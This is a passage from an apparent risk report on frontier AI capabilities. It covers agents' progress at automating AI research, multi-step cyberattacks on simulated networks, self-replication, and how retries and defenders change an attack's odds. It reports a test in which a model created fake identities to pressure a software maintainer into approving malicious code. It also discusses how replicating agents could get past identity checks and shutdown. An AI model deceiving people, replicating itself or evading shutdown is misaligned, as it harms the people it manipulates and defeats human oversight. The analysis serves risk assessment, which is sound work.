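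The last obstacles to full automation therefore seem to be judgment and original work on the hardest problems. But AI research could become dangerous before agents overcome them. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind but criticised the report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. By November, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

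If agents lag in research taste, people can supply the missing judgment while agents do everything else. The lag therefore keeps people involved for longer, but it doesn't necessarily slow progress enough for them to manage the risks.

#### Multi-step cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures whether agents can carry out a whole attack on simulated computer networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports results for seven models on a company network that takes 32 steps to compromise and an industrial control system that takes seven. With equal token budgets, the average steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for a 2024 version of GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget tenfold increased progress by up to 59%. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged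 fewer than two steps.

In April, the institute found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, completed all 32 steps on the company network in three of ten attempts. It did not complete the industrial system in those tests. Anthropic and its rivals have released much stronger models since then, so that result is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

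These results fit the earlier evidence about length and hidden state. An agent starts with little knowledge of the network, but it can explore, and it usually learns at once whether an action worked. If all 32 steps had to succeed one after another, a 30% chance of finishing would require about 96% reliability on each step. Agents reached that level quickly because they could see their mistakes and try again.

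However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for the agent. The tests therefore left out timing and irreversible mistakes, which are probably the features most likely to stop an attack on a well-defended network. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out. An agent would get through 32 steps unnoticed only 19% of the time, and a 30% chance of success would fall to about 6%. Real networks vary greatly, and many organisations have no one watching closely enough to respond in time.

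#### Self-sustaining replication

An AI system that replicates itself would have to obtain money and computing power, copy its own model, start the copy elsewhere and keep it running. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests these stages separately, in 20 groups of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks.

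Models could already rent computing power and copy model files when security was simple. They had the most trouble passing service providers' customer identity checks and keeping agents running reliably over long periods. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

Those two obstacles involve different features. An identity check requires documents and a history that the agent doesn't have and that better reasoning alone can't supply. Long-term survival requires the agent to notice and fix problems that appear without warning, such as an unpaid bill or a closed account. Survival is also hard to check, because a copy that works today may fail next month. Both tests date from 2025, so they are better evidence of which parts came late than of what current models can't do.

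Agents may also get past obstacles in ways that their testers did not foresee. Bot Mutiny summarises Anthropic's account of a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. Deceiving a volunteer is much easier than passing a bank's checks, but the episode is a reason to consider that agents may try to manipulate people whose approval they need.

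A person could also help with the part an agent can't do. This would no longer be full autonomy, but the harm could be just as great. *RepliBench* concludes that replication might become possible soon through further progress or with human assistance. An obstacle that one helper can remove in an hour gives much less protection than one that needs a person's attention every day.

### Whether a lagging feature gives protection

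A low success rate sounds reassuring, but an agent that fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of success. On a METR curve with a slope of 0.6, raising the success rate of a single attempt to 90% would require more than seven doublings, or just over two years at the current pace. Retrying gives the same 90% chance immediately, at 22 times the cost. With a 30% success rate, like the one in the institute's April test, seven attempts are enough to pass 90%.

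Real attempts are rarely independent, as Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of repeated runs showed. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time because it always succeeds against one target in ten and never against the rest. Trying one randomly chosen target 22 times leaves the chance of success at 10%, but trying 22 different targets raises it to 90%. Repeated attempts may therefore fail against a particular well-defended company, even when an agent that tries many companies is very likely to succeed against at least one.

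Retrying also works only if someone can recognise a success. Success is easy to recognise when an agent has gained access to a system or started a working copy. In AI research, an agent might run 22 experiments and pick the one with the highest score, but if the score is misleading, the winner may be the experiment that best exploited the score's flaws. The difficulty of checking results therefore gives more protection against automated research than against the other two projects, though people can still pick out the good results.

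The protection is strongest where a failed attempt can end the project. If each failure has a probability d of doing so, and the agent otherwise keeps trying for as long as it likes, its overall chance of success is

p / (p + d(1 − p))

For an agent with a 10% chance per attempt, this gives:

| Chance that a failure ends the project | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0% | Close to 100%, given enough attempts |
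| 5% | 69% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% (one attempt only) | 10% |

Even a fairly small chance of being shut down removes much of the benefit of retrying. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* similarly argue that, in ordinary work, users need higher success rates when results are hard to verify or failure has serious consequences. Mistakes are tolerable in software with good backups but often not in military operations.

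How much protection a lagging feature gives therefore depends partly on the defenders. If a company notices a failed intrusion within minutes and closes off the route, the agent gets few attempts instead of many. A provider can likewise limit attempts at replication by finding one unauthorised copy and using it to trace the rest. If nobody notices the failures, or each organisation keeps quiet about its own, an agent that fails nine times out of ten can keep trying elsewhere.
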